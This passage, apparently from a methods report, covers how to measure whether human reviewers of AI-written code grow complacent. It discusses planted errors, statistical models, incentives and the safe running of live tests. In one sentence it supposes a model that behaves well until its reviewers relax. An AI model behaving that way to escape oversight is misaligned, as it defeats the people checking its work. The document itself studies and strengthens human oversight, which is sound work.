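When each reviewer meets several planted errors, the results are not independent, because careful reviewers catch more of the errors than careless ones do. So 320 results from 40 people contain less information about the hit rate than one result from each of 320 people. In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects seemed easier to catch straight after a visible failure. A test of this effect that treated every task as independent gave a p-value of 0.023. Accounting for the grouping by participant raised it to 0.046, which is weaker evidence.

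A logistic mixed model handles this by giving each reviewer and each planted error its own adjustment. It turns a score x into a probability, as in the model of failure reports described earlier. With invented numbers, the score might be:

x = 1.4 − 0.10 × hours into the sitting − 0.35 × hundreds of changes so far + reviewer + item

The coefficient for hours measures tiredness, and the one for changes measures the longer decline. The reviewer term is positive for people who catch more errors than average, and the item term is positive for errors that are easier to catch than average. The model assumes that each of these two terms follows a bell curve centered on zero, and estimates the width of each curve.

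A typical reviewer has an 80% chance of catching a typical error at the very start. By the 380th change, that chance is 52% at the beginning of a sitting and 42% after four hours. If the reviewer terms have a standard deviation of 1, a fresh reviewer who is one standard deviation more careful than average would have a 74% chance at the 380th change, and one equally far below average would have a 28% chance. The model can separate tiredness from the longer decline only if planted errors come at varied times of day, which is another reason to place them at random.

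The reliable stretch can be measured by "changes so far" or by the number of changes since the last planted error, since a reviewer who has just met an error may be more alert. The designer can include both measures, but shouldn't count from the last error the reviewer caught. With one planted error per 50 changes, a reviewer who catches 80% of them goes about 63 changes between catches, and one who catches 30% goes about 167. The longest stretches would then come mostly from careless reviewers, which could look like a decline even if nobody's checking had changed.

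The item term matters because a company usually wants to know about more than the 16 errors it planted. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed models for a similar problem in testing AI systems, and distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across all questions of that kind. In the comparison of 22 language models that NIST's *New Report* summarises, the broader measure had wider intervals, and some pairs of models differed reliably only on the fixed set. A company could likewise be confident that reviewers got worse at catching its 16 planted errors but much less confident about natural ones. The mixed model can't correct for planted errors that differ in kind from natural errors.

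The designer may also need to include a term for the date in the statistical model. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how such a term accounts for good and bad days in military equipment tests. The term works only if the stretches start on different dates. Otherwise, the date and the length of the stretch increase together, and their effects can't be separated.

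Mixed models can also include people whom simpler methods exclude. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined records of people reviewing code changes from AI agents and found that approval rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their experience. To separate experience from calendar time, the paper fitted a separate logistic model for each of 343 reviewers. Experience had a positive coefficient for 65% of them, while calendar time had almost no average effect. The paper had to exclude another 57 reviewers, 52 who never approved a change and 5 who always did, because a separate model can't estimate a trend for someone whose decision never varies. A mixed model can include them by also using data from the other reviewers.

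This is the closest field evidence to the running example, and it fits the idea that people relax with experience. The changes didn't get smaller over time, and approval of human-written code fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But the records don't show how many of the approved changes were wrong. Reviewers may have learned which warning signs to ignore, and researchers would need changes with known errors to tell whether reviewers also missed more.

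Planting errors gives a more precise estimate with fewer reviewers. If the decline is roughly a straight line, planting eight errors for each of 40 reviewers would estimate the fall from the first block of changes to the last with a margin of about 16 points either way. The early and late groups in the one-error test need 80 people for a margin of 20 points. However, the 16-point margin applies only to oversight with planted errors.

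### Time until someone reports a lasting failure

When a model becomes permanently less accurate, the main outcome is how long each reviewer takes to report the decline. Some never report it, so an average over only those who do can be misleading. For example, 30 of 40 reviewers in one group might report the decline after an average of eight wrong changes, while only 4 of 40 in another group report it, after an average of three. The second group has the lower average but far worse oversight, because most of its reviewers never reported the decline.

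Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, also uses data from reviewers who never report a decline. If a reviewer has received 20 wrong changes by the end of the test without reporting a decline, their time to report, counted in wrong changes, is longer than 20. Statisticians call such a result right-censored.

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of people who still haven't reported at each point. Suppose 8 of 40 reviewers report the decline by their fourth wrong change, which leaves 80%. Two of the other 32 then go on leave. Of the 30 who remain, 6 report by the eighth wrong change, which leaves 80% of that group. The estimated share who still haven't reported is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The two who went on leave count for as long as they took part.

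This estimate is valid only if reviewers' dropping out is unrelated to how soon they would have reported a failure. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* calls this the most important assumption in all such methods. If bored reviewers stop reading and then drop out, the data from those who remain will make oversight look quicker than it was.

Researchers often compare groups using Cox regression, which estimates how much more likely people in one group are to report at any given moment, among those who haven't yet reported. *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* (2025) used it to study how fast 18 people found faults in statistical programs. They found a first fault within five minutes in 83% of tasks with a new debugging tool and 6% without it. Everyone did their first task without the tool, so practice may explain part of the difference. The estimated rate of finding a first fault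 was 30 times as high with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from about 7 to 134. A code-review test with few reports would have similarly wide intervals.

Some reviewers may never notice the failure, however long the test lasts. *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays*, which timed how quickly people spotted changes in pictures, assumed that everyone would eventually find every change. That is plausible for people searching a picture, but not for a reviewer who has stopped reading. If the Kaplan–Meier curve flattens while many reviewers still haven't reported the failure, the designer can use a model that includes a share of reviewers who never will. Five days of data may not be enough to tell those reviewers from slow ones.

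Some reviewers will report a decline before anything has gone wrong. These reports are false alarms, but the designer shouldn't exclude these reviewers, because that would leave a less suspicious group than the one that started. The main comparison should count reports in the failing and control groups over the same period and keep every reviewer in the total.

Tan and colleagues used a simpler method in the phone-inspection experiment described earlier. They recorded, yes or no, whether each person had reported a failure by the 20th, 40th, 60th, 80th and 100th trial. When the aid's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, the modeled probability of a report was 3% after 20 trials and 28% after 60, about half the probability after 100. When accuracy stayed at 90%, the probability was 1% after 20 trials and 4% after 60.

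This method is easy to explain and suits a test in which nobody leaves early. But it turned 720 results into 3,600 by counting each one at five points, and anyone who has reported by the 20th trial automatically counts as having reported by the four later points too. The statistical model adjusted for differences between people but not for this repetition, so its intervals may be too narrow.

If each reviewer faces several lasting failures, the analysis must also account for some reviewers being generally quicker to respond than others. *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, a study of smartwatch alarms, used a shared frailty model, which gives each person a multiplier on their chance of responding at any moment.

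Failures in ordinary operation are harder to analyse because some remain undiscovered. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogued silent failures in an AI agent system over eight weeks. Any failure still undiscovered at the end is missing from the data, so the recorded discovery times probably understate how long failures go unnoticed. In a planned test, the designer knows when every failure began and who hasn't found it.

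### How little a clean record proves

If reviewers catch all 30 planted errors in a test, the observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could still be about 10%. At that rate, reviewers would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that when an event hasn't happened in n attempts, the upper 95% limit for its probability is about 3/n. That limit is 10% for 30 attempts, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. The exact calculation for 30 attempts gives 9.5%, and the stricter two-sided version in University of York's *single event* gives 11.6%.

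A clean record gives even less information about decline. If the 30 errors were spread evenly over ten days, only three fell on the last day, and catching all three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% that day. The rule also assumes independent results, so if one excellent reviewer made all 30 catches, other reviewers could still miss more than 10% of errors.

### What to fix in advance and what to publish

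An analyst who tries several definitions of a catch, several curves and several ways of excluding reviewers will often find a decline somewhere. The company should therefore preregister its plan, which means writing it down before the first reviewer starts and storing a dated copy where nobody can alter it. The plan should specify the main comparison (in the running example, early against late), the number of reviewers, the positions of the errors, and what a reviewer must write for a flag to count as a catch. It should also cover which curve or model the company will fit, and what the company will do if the fit fails or gives an impossible floor.

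The plan has to include a rule for when to stop recruiting. If the company checks the results five times and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist rises from 5% to about 14%. Nartker and colleagues set their stopping rule beforehand. For the first experiment, they recruited people in batches of 100 until 100 had failed to notice the unexpected line.

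Exclusion rules need care, because poor performance may be what the test is meant to measure. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did ten blocks of a monitoring task in 18 minutes. Their sensitivity fell by a standardised 0.40 with regular feedback and 1.09 without it. The researchers excluded anyone with more false alarms than hits. That makes sense for removing people who misunderstood the task, but a similar rule in the code-review test could remove reviewers who had stopped checking by day ten. The company should exclude people only for what they did on the first morning, when all three groups review the same 19 correct changes.

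Results should include everyone who started, alongside any analysis with exclusions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), for example, repeats its main comparison in the 94 people from the initial randomised sample who met the preregistered criteria. Those whose own written policies governed an AI agent blocked 25 percentage points fewer unauthorised actions than those who oversaw it without such policies (95% interval 10 to 40), which was similar to the main result. The paper also labels an unplanned analysis of approval prompts as exploratory, and warns that it can't show cause and effect because the policies had already filtered which prompts people saw.

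For each group, the company should publish how many people started, left, caught the error and missed it, as well as false alarms, time spent on each change and the results for each planted error. It should publish uncertainty intervals even when it finds no decline, because with 40 people per group the measured curve could look flat even if the true catch rate fell by 20 points. With reviewers' consent, it can also release the anonymous results and analysis code so that others can try different curves. The company should keep the planted errors secret until it has stopped using them, because someone who has read about an error can't be fairly tested on whether they notice it.

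## Telling poor oversight from sensible trust

A reviewer who catches fewer errors on day ten than on day one may still be doing the job properly. Careful reading takes time, and each correct change is a reason to spend less time on the next. In the invented results above, the fall in the hit rate from 80% to 50% would show that more errors were getting through. To show that the reviewers were complacent, the company would also have to work out how much checking was appropriate.

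### Why complacency needs a standard

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that missing a fault does not prove complacency. Someone watching several displays can look at only one at a time, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes miss a fault. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than the best strategy required. Calling someone complacent also blames them, but Moray and Inagaki warned that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

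A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey included such a standard in its definition of complacency. By that definition, a person is complacent when they monitor an automated system less often than some standard or optimal rate and, as a result, miss a failure or react late. The ten-day test records the misses, and the review tool logs how much people checked, but the designer has to work out the optimal rate separately.

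Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) did this for a flight simulation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They scored the efficiency of each way of dividing attention between the tasks, one of which was automated. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from earlier research, they found that people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than others did, but became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that it explained the poor monitoring.

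### How long checking pays

A check is worth making if, on average, it saves more time than it takes. The average saving is the time lost to a missed error, multiplied by the chance that the output is wrong and by the share of errors that a check catches.

A reviewer can estimate the chance of an error from the model's record. Suppose that before seeing any output, they consider every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n correct outputs and no wrong ones, the chance that the next output is wrong is:

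1 / (n + 2)

This is 50% at the start, 8% after ten correct outputs and 1% after 98. Now suppose that a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that a missed error costs 100 minutes of repair work. The average saving from a check is:

0.8 × 100 / (n + 2) = 80 / (n + 2) minutes

The saving falls from 6.7 minutes after ten correct outputs to 2 minutes after 38, and from then on checking no longer saves time overall. In the running example, the 38th correct output comes near the end of the first day. By this calculation, a reviewer would then be right to approve nine days of changes unread, even with a hit rate of zero.

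The cutoff depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Checking stops paying after |
|---|---|
| None | 38 correct outputs |
| A missed error costs 1,000 minutes | 398 correct outputs |
| The reviewer starts out expecting one output in 10 to be wrong | 30 correct outputs |
| The reviewer starts out expecting one output in 100 to be wrong | It never pays |
| The reviewer knows only that earlier outputs passed a check | 48 correct outputs |

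The two rows about expectations replace the 2 in the formula with 10 and 100. The last row allows for errors that earlier checks missed. Since a check misses a fifth of errors, an output that passes may still be wrong, so the estimated chance of an error is about 25% higher.

The time lost to a missed error matters most here. Someone who still reads every change on day ten is wasting time if a missed error loses the company 100 minutes, but if it loses 1,000, someone who has stopped reading is neglecting the job. The company should agree on these figures before the test, because afterwards it could easily choose ones that make the reviewers look careless or sensible.

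### A model that can change

The calculation assumes the model has a constant error rate. That is reasonable for a fixed model doing the same kind of work, but companies update their models and give them new tasks. The faults in Claude Code described earlier reached users through ordinary updates. A model that behaves well until its reviewers relax would also break the assumption. In all these cases, 379 correct changes are good evidence of how the model used to behave, but weaker evidence that the next change will be correct.

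A better standard allows for a sudden failure. Suppose the model makes no errors until, with a small probability h at each output, it changes and gets 20% of outputs wrong. The reviewer checks one output in m, chosen at random, and the company repairs the model as soon as they catch an error. A reviewer who checks everything lets an average of 0.25 errors through before the first catch, and one who checks one output in m lets through 1.25m − 1. With the same costs as before, the average cost per output is approximately:

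2/m + h × 100 × (1.25m − 1) minutes

This is lowest when m = √(0.016/h). If the model fails once in 1,000 outputs on average, or every 25 working days at 40 a day, the reviewer should check one output in four. If it fails once in 10,000 outputs, or about once a working year, they should check one in 13. The right rate is never zero, and it doesn't depend on how long the model has been reliable, because in this example a failure is equally likely at every output.

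A reviewer who follows this standard would do badly in the ten-day test. If they check one change in four and catch 80% of the errors in those they check, they have a 20% chance of catching a single planted error. But if the model started getting 20% of its changes wrong, they would catch an error after about 25 changes on average, in less than a day. A company that mainly worries about lasting failures should therefore test whether reviewers catch those before it criticises them for missing a single error.

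### When a better model gets less checking

Less checking can accompany better results, as long as the model stays reliable. Compare two models whose overseers have adapted to them:

| | Less reliable model | More reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal error rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 30% |
| Errors let through per 10,000 outputs | 20 | 7 |
| Errors let through per 1,000 outputs if 20% become wrong | 40 | 140 |

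A company that looked only at hit rates would prefer the less reliable model, although almost three times as many errors normally get past oversight with that model as with the more reliable one. If both models start getting 20% of outputs wrong and the hit rates stay the same, 3.5 times as many errors get through with the more reliable model as with the less reliable one.

In normal operation, the more reliable model makes 1.3 fewer errors per 1,000 outputs than the other model, but after a failure it makes 100 more. It is the better choice if failures affect less than about 1.3% of outputs, which is equivalent to about three working days a year.

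But the hit rates probably won't stay the same. Overseers of the more reliable model normally catch about one error per 3,300 outputs. After the failure, someone who reviews 40 outputs a day would catch an average of 2.4 errors a day, with a 92% chance of catching at least one on the first day. If that prompts them to check everything again, the damage is limited, but if they correct the error and carry on as before, they will keep missing 140 errors per 1,000 outputs. In the flight simulation described earlier, people who were used to constant reliability improved after the automation failed completely, but still did worse than the others. A test of a lasting failure should therefore record how overseers change their checking after they first catch an error.

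### Recruiters who might have done better by checking less

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less careful. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview. They had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, for which real test scores were available. Dell'Acqua randomly gave them AI recommendations of different quality or none, and told them which kind they had. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* gives the three AI systems' accuracy as about 99%, 85% and 75%.

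Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with the 85% accurate system spent less time on each résumé, were more likely to follow the AI's recommendation, and were less accurate than those with the 75% accurate system. He concluded that companies may sometimes get better results from a worse AI.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. On Collins's reading, recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% system and 74.4% with the 85% system. Recruiters with the 85% system would have scored about 85% by copying every recommendation. They put in less effort than the others, but by this standard they still overruled the AI too often.

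Collins also doubts that a repeat of the study would find the same difference between the two groups. The clearest result, from a measure that took recruiters' confidence into account, was only just statistically significant. The descriptions of the systems also differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, recruiters read that one had performed "very well" and the other "well", and such differences in wording might have affected how closely they checked.

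Collins's argument applies when people are worse at the task than the AI. A code reviewer can be useful even if the model writes better code, because the reviewer can run a change and see that it fails. The company can test whether review helps by comparing three figures for the same set of changes: how many are wrong if it accepts them all, how many are wrong after review, and how many correct changes the reviewers spoil or delay. If review doesn't reduce the total harm from errors and delays even when reviewers are fresh, the company loses nothing when they later check less.

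### Approval of agents' code

The same question arises with real code reviews. *Habituation at the Gate*, the June 2026 paper discussed earlier, covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes from AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their experience, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the earlier and later halves of their own reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving.

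The paper offers three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust. They may have had too much work and let more changes through to clear the backlog. Or they may have approved out of habit and read less carefully, which is the explanation the paper favours.

The main argument for habit is that reviewers commented less as they approved more. Those whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review on average, while those whose rate stayed stable wrote about as many as before. According to the paper, reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. But by the calculation above, someone with good reason to trust a model should also spend less time checking it. Comments are also a poor measure of how closely someone reads, because people mostly comment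 when they want something changed. Better code would receive fewer comments even from someone who read every line.

The evidence for overwork is also weak. The median time from when a change was submitted to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time the change spent waiting, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading. Reviewers' delays had no clear relation to their approval rates.

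The rise was specific to agents' code. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's changes in the same projects. By June, they approved agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often than people's. Reviewers might have started to trust agents too much, but the agents might also have improved, since their developers updated them during 2025. The paper's attempt to separate experience from calendar time doesn't settle this, because each reviewer gains experience only as time passes.

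The paper's biggest gap is the lack of a measure of code quality. Suppose reviewers at first approve 80% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. An approval rate of 27.9% then means about 26% of changes are good. Approval could rise to 42.4% because the share of good changes rises to 46% while reviewers stay just as careful. The same rise could happen because reviewers start approving 29% of bad changes while the code stays the same. The approval records would look identical, but about four times as many bad changes would get through in the second case.

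To tell poor oversight from sensible trust, researchers could have experts recheck a random sample of early and late changes without knowing when each was submitted or whether reviewers approved it. If a larger share of the approved changes are bad in the late sample, but the submitted changes are no worse overall, reviewers have become worse at screening. Counting approved changes that programmers later had to undo would take less work. But late changes have had less time to cause trouble, so researchers would need to track every change for the same length of time.

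Approval rates in other settings have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex, though it also says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3% of requests are unsafe, a perfect overseer and someone who refused 3% at random would both approve 97%.

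Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code users, reports that new users interrupt in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. Some of that rise may replace refusals, because a user who no longer approves each step has to interrupt to stop one. Neither figure shows how many harmful actions users prevented.

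### What reviewers gain from checking

Checking can be worthwhile for the company but not for the reviewer, who does the work and may gain nothing from catching an error. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's analysis of this conflict. When a model's errors are rare, people spend nearly all their checking time on correct output, so it becomes expensive to reward them enough to stay vigilant. A company may then reasonably delay using the model, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable model that keeps people engaged.

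Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If a company pays a fixed amount for each output that is correct after review, and the model is wrong with probability p, checking can improve the result only in that fraction of cases. As p falls, the pay needed to keep people checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More complicated schemes, such as a bonus for high accuracy over a month, may slow the growth, but the cost still rises without limit as long as pay depends only on how many final outputs are correct.

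In the earlier bonus example, one change in 400 is wrong, and ten minutes of careful reading raises the chance of catching an error from 40% to 90%. Suppose reviewers would want $10 for that effort. Careful reading makes a change only 0.125 percentage points more likely to end up correct, so the company would have to pay an $8,000 bonus for every correct change. If the model's error rate fell to one in 4,000, the bonus would rise to $80,000.

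Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. The incentive then depends on how often the company chooses to plant errors, not on how often the model makes them. If 2% of changes contain a planted error, a bonus of $1,000 per catch would make careful reading worth $10 a change. Reviewers who read carefully would earn an average of $18 a change.

Paying $8,000 for each natural error caught, and nothing for other changes, would also cost $18 a change on average. Yin and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this scheme, because the payment depends on whether the model was wrong as well as on the final result. But a careful reviewer would earn the bonus only about once every ten days, and many people would prefer a steadier income. Such a large bonus would also tempt reviewers to report harmless quirks as errors.

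These results rest on the assumption that people weigh only money against effort, and Yin and colleagues tested their method on simulated workers. Real reviewers may also care about their reputation, their colleagues or the software's users. Still, in *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues identify incentives as one cause of overreliance on AI advice, so a company should consider incentives before it blames reviewers' attitudes.

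The test can check whether incentives explain a decline in the hit rate. The designer offers half the early group and half the late group a bonus for catching errors, starting on the morning of the test error. Suppose the hit rate is 80% early and 50% late without the bonus, and 82% early and 78% late with it. Late reviewers can then still find the error, but have had too little reason to look for it. The early group needs the same offer because a bonus also makes reviewers more alert.

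### Separating sensible trust from its rivals

A reviewer whose trust is sensible should check more when a missed error would do more harm. The designer can test this by giving every reviewer a mix of changes to payment code, where a missed error wastes 1,000 minutes, and to an internal report, where it wastes 100. The briefing states both figures. If errors are equally common in both and the error rate is constant, the calculation above shows that checking the report stops being worthwhile after 38 correct changes, while checking payment code is still worthwhile at the 380th.

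Half the reviewers in each group get the test error in payment code and the other half get it in the report. Suppose fresh reviewers catch 75% of the errors in both. If the late group catches 70% in payment code and 25% in the report, its members have mostly cut back where checking is least useful. If it catches 45% in both, they have cut back without regard to how much harm a missed error would do, which is much better evidence of complacency. Reading times in the logs should follow the same pattern, because a difference in catch rates alone could come from a few lucky catches.

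Testing for lost skill requires a different comparison. People who have approved code for weeks without reading it closely may get worse at finding errors, even when they try. After the main test, the designer can give the late group five new changes, tell them that one contains an error, and ask them to find it. Fresh reviewers get the same task and warning. If both groups do equally well, the late group has kept its skill and probably missed the original error because it wasn't looking closely.

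Several explanations can be true at once, and suspicion can hide the effects of the others by making people more careful than usual. Each comparison should include false alarms as well as hits, because a change in hits may only reflect how willing people are to flag an output, rather than how well they spot failures.

| Explanation | Comparison group that would expose it | Result that would support it |
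|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Late reviewers who meet the error early in the day or just after a break | They catch it more often than late reviewers who meet it at the end of a long sitting |
| Lost skill | Late and fresh reviewers who both know that one of five changes is wrong | The late reviewers still find fewer errors |
| Harder items | Fresh reviewers who get the late group's error on their first morning | They miss it about as often as the late group does |
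| Suspicion | Reviewers with the same length of experience who don't know when testing takes place | They catch fewer errors than reviewers who expect a test |
| Rational trust | Late reviewers who get the error in code where a miss is known to be costly | They check that code closely and cut back mainly where a miss is cheap |

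## Running the test on people at work

A reviewer who misses a planted error in a laboratory does no harm, but at work the same miss could send faulty code to customers, and the reviewer's manager may want to know who missed it. A live test therefore needs both a reliable way to remove every planted error and clear rules about the results.

Some work is too dangerous to test live. Hunter and colleagues, for example, would allow drills in nuclear command and control only in a dedicated training environment. They also advise caution where people work under time pressure or can't reverse their decisions, because the organisers may not be able to end a drill before it does harm. Code review is a fairly safe place for a live test if the company can hold back an approved change before release.

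### Removing planted errors

Someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the planted errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where people check single outputs, from systemic oversight, where people look for problems across many tasks, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. The reviewers do real-time oversight. An engineer responsible for systemic oversight could keep the list, and a compliance officer could keep a second copy. Neither should report to a manager whose bonus depends on the hit rate, because that manager would benefit if the planted errors were easy to catch.

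Before the error enters the queue, the list holder records the change's ID number, the faulty lines, the corrected twin, the reviewer's name and the date. When the reviewer approves the change, the release system finds the ID on the list, blocks the faulty version and substitutes the twin. It should match the ID rather than the text, because reviewers sometimes edit a change before they approve it. If the reviewer rejects the change and the company's AI model automatically revises rejected work, the model could send the same error back to the same reviewer, so the list holder should return the twin instead.

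One safeguard isn't enough, because reviewers may approve many of the planted errors. If 40 reviewers get 320 planted errors and catch 60%, they approve the other 128. A block that fails 1% of the time would then have a 72% chance of letting at least one through. Adding a second, independent check with the same failure rate cuts that chance to about 1.3%. Two checks that read the same list aren't independent, since both would miss an error that wasn't on the list. The second check could instead use the model's output log and stop any change attributed to the model that isn't in the log.

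At the end of each day, the list holder counts the planted errors. Each should be flagged, withdrawn or still waiting for review. If 32 went out and only 31 are accounted for, nothing should be released until someone finds the missing one.

### A lost list or a real failure

If the list disappears, the release system should stop releasing AI-written changes until the holder restores the second copy. If both copies are gone, people can use the output log to identify most planted changes, because the model didn't write them. If that doesn't work, they have to recheck everything since the last complete count. With daily counts, they would recheck at most 1,600 changes, which takes 320 hours at 12 minutes each. Without daily counts, they might have to recheck all 16,000, which takes 3,200 hours.

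A leaked list can also do harm if it describes working security holes, so the company should test reviewers on such holes only in a copy of the system that customers never use.

When a real failure occurs during the test, planted errors can waste the time of the people fixing it. Worse, someone may dismiss a real alarm as part of the test. Staff should therefore treat every flag as real until the list holder confirms otherwise, and someone with access to the list must be on call whenever the test is running. Hunter and colleagues suggest letting some doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high. A software company could similarly let senior engineers suspend the test without giving a reason. The list holder would then remove the planted errors still awaiting approval, confirm that those already approved have been withdrawn, and tell the people handling the incident which changes they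 can ignore.

A real failure during the test also affects the data. If the model causes a serious outage on day nine, the planted error on day ten is no longer the first failure the late group sees, and the early group may have heard about the outage before starting the test. The company then needs new reviewers for the original comparison. It can resume a test with repeated planted errors later, but it should mark the date of the interruption in the analysis.

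### What staff should know

The usual compromise is to tell everyone that tests happen, but not when. Complete secrecy would give the most natural behaviour, but staff who discovered the test might feel that the company had tricked them. Giving staff a full timetable would be more open, but it would make the test useless for measurement.

A general warning may make the test only slightly less realistic, judging by the studies of peer reviewers and radiologists described earlier, but neither measured whether such a warning slows a decline over time. The company should announce it well before the test, give every group the same wording, and log how long reviews take before and after the announcement. If the average rises from 10 minutes to 14 and stays there, the test is measuring how people review when they expect to be tested.

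Reviewers also need to know what the company will record, who will see results with names attached, how long the company will keep the results and whether they can affect anyone's job. Employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, so they should be able to decline through someone who doesn't manage them. The company should publish how many declined, because less careful reviewers may be more likely to opt out.

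Even with consent, a test can harm the people who take part. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked at any moment, and recommend monitoring morale. Staff might also start rejecting good AI advice, or avoid the drills by using AI tools the company doesn't monitor. The debriefing should address these risks. In the running example, it should happen after everyone has finished, so nobody can warn the others. The designer would show reviewers the error and its correction, give the group's hit rate, and explain that a single mistake doesn't make someone a bad reviewer or the model useless.

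### Whether results should count against individuals

There are serious arguments for holding people responsible for what they miss. In some jobs, a miss can kill someone, and many airports already require retraining for screeners who score low on planted threats. People may also check more carefully if their misses have consequences. Hunter and colleagues propose starting with a simple warning and sending people to a course only if they keep following bad advice.

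One argument against disciplining reviewers for low scores is that the scores can be low by chance. If all 40 reviewers have a 75% chance of catching each planted error, about four or five of them will catch no more than half of their eight errors, even though they are as good at catching errors as the rest.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors to monitor oversight, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data in performance evaluations. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer whose job depends on the share of planted errors they catch can raise it by flagging anything doubtful.

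Finally, a low hit rate may not be the reviewer's fault. If a company allows five minutes for a review that takes 12, the company is mainly to blame. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) warns that people who oversee AI agents can become "liability sponges", who absorb the blame for failures that others helped cause. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also says that putting a person in the process shouldn't be a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

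For a ten-day test with eight results per person, the case against using individual results is stronger. The company should promise in writing to use only group results, and show each reviewer's results only to that reviewer. If it later collects hundreds of results per person, it could use low scores to offer training, after checking workloads and the difficulty of the errors. It shouldn't do this with results it has already collected, because breaking the promise once would make reviewers unlikely to participate honestly in later tests.

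### How a live test goes wrong

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted changes without finding the errors in them. If they flag 4% of the corrected twins in the first block and 25% in the last, while their false-alarm rate on ordinary changes stays at 4%, they have probably learned a cue. Flagging a change within seconds of opening it is another sign. Before the test, the designer can show a few colleagues only the titles, lengths and submission times of some changes and ask them to guess which are planted. If they do better than chance, the planted changes need to be better disguised.

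Reviewers may also warn each other. If they do, and a whole team gets the same faulty change, the share who catch it jumps after the first person flags it. For example, 45% of those who reach the change before that flag might catch it, compared with 85% of those who reach it afterwards. Slower reviewers reach it later and may be more careful anyway, so the designer should check how slow reviewers did on teams where nobody flagged it early. If only 50% of them caught it, a warning is the more likely explanation for the jump. Near-identical wording in several people's reports also suggests a warning. Giving teammates different errors makes warnings less useful.

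If the company tests only in certain weeks, staff may find out and flag everything until the week is over. Hits and false alarms then rise together:

| Week | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Test | 85% | 25% | 1.71 | −0.18 |

The hit rate looks much better, but only because reviewers are flagging changes more readily. With 40 reviewers and 8,000 changes a week, they also raise about 1,600 extra false alarms. If planted errors are spread over the year, reviewers no longer have an incentive to be careful for just one week.

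Some reviewers may get the same error twice, perhaps because they changed teams or the company reused an old error. If the hit rate is 55% on new errors and 90% on repeated ones, memory is raising the average. The list should record every error each person has received, including any shown in a debriefing. The analysis can then keep the first encounter and drop the second.

### Remedies with experimental evidence

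If the test shows that detection has fallen, the company should first use the comparisons in the previous section to find the cause. A break won't help someone who has lost the skill to find errors, and training won't help someone who has no time to read the code. The company should also check that the fall is worth correcting.

Letting people experience failures during training is one tested remedy. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants met rare failures of the aid in training, while the others only learned that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures went on to check more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice, but still not all of it. Participants who followed wrong advice tended to have checked less.

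For code reviewers, this would mean practising on realistic changes, some with hidden errors, and then seeing which ones they missed. But the experiment was small and doesn't show whether the benefit would last for months. Ebinger and colleagues found that drivers' trust and attention to the road returned to their earlier levels within minutes of a failure, so the effect of a single training session may wear off quickly.

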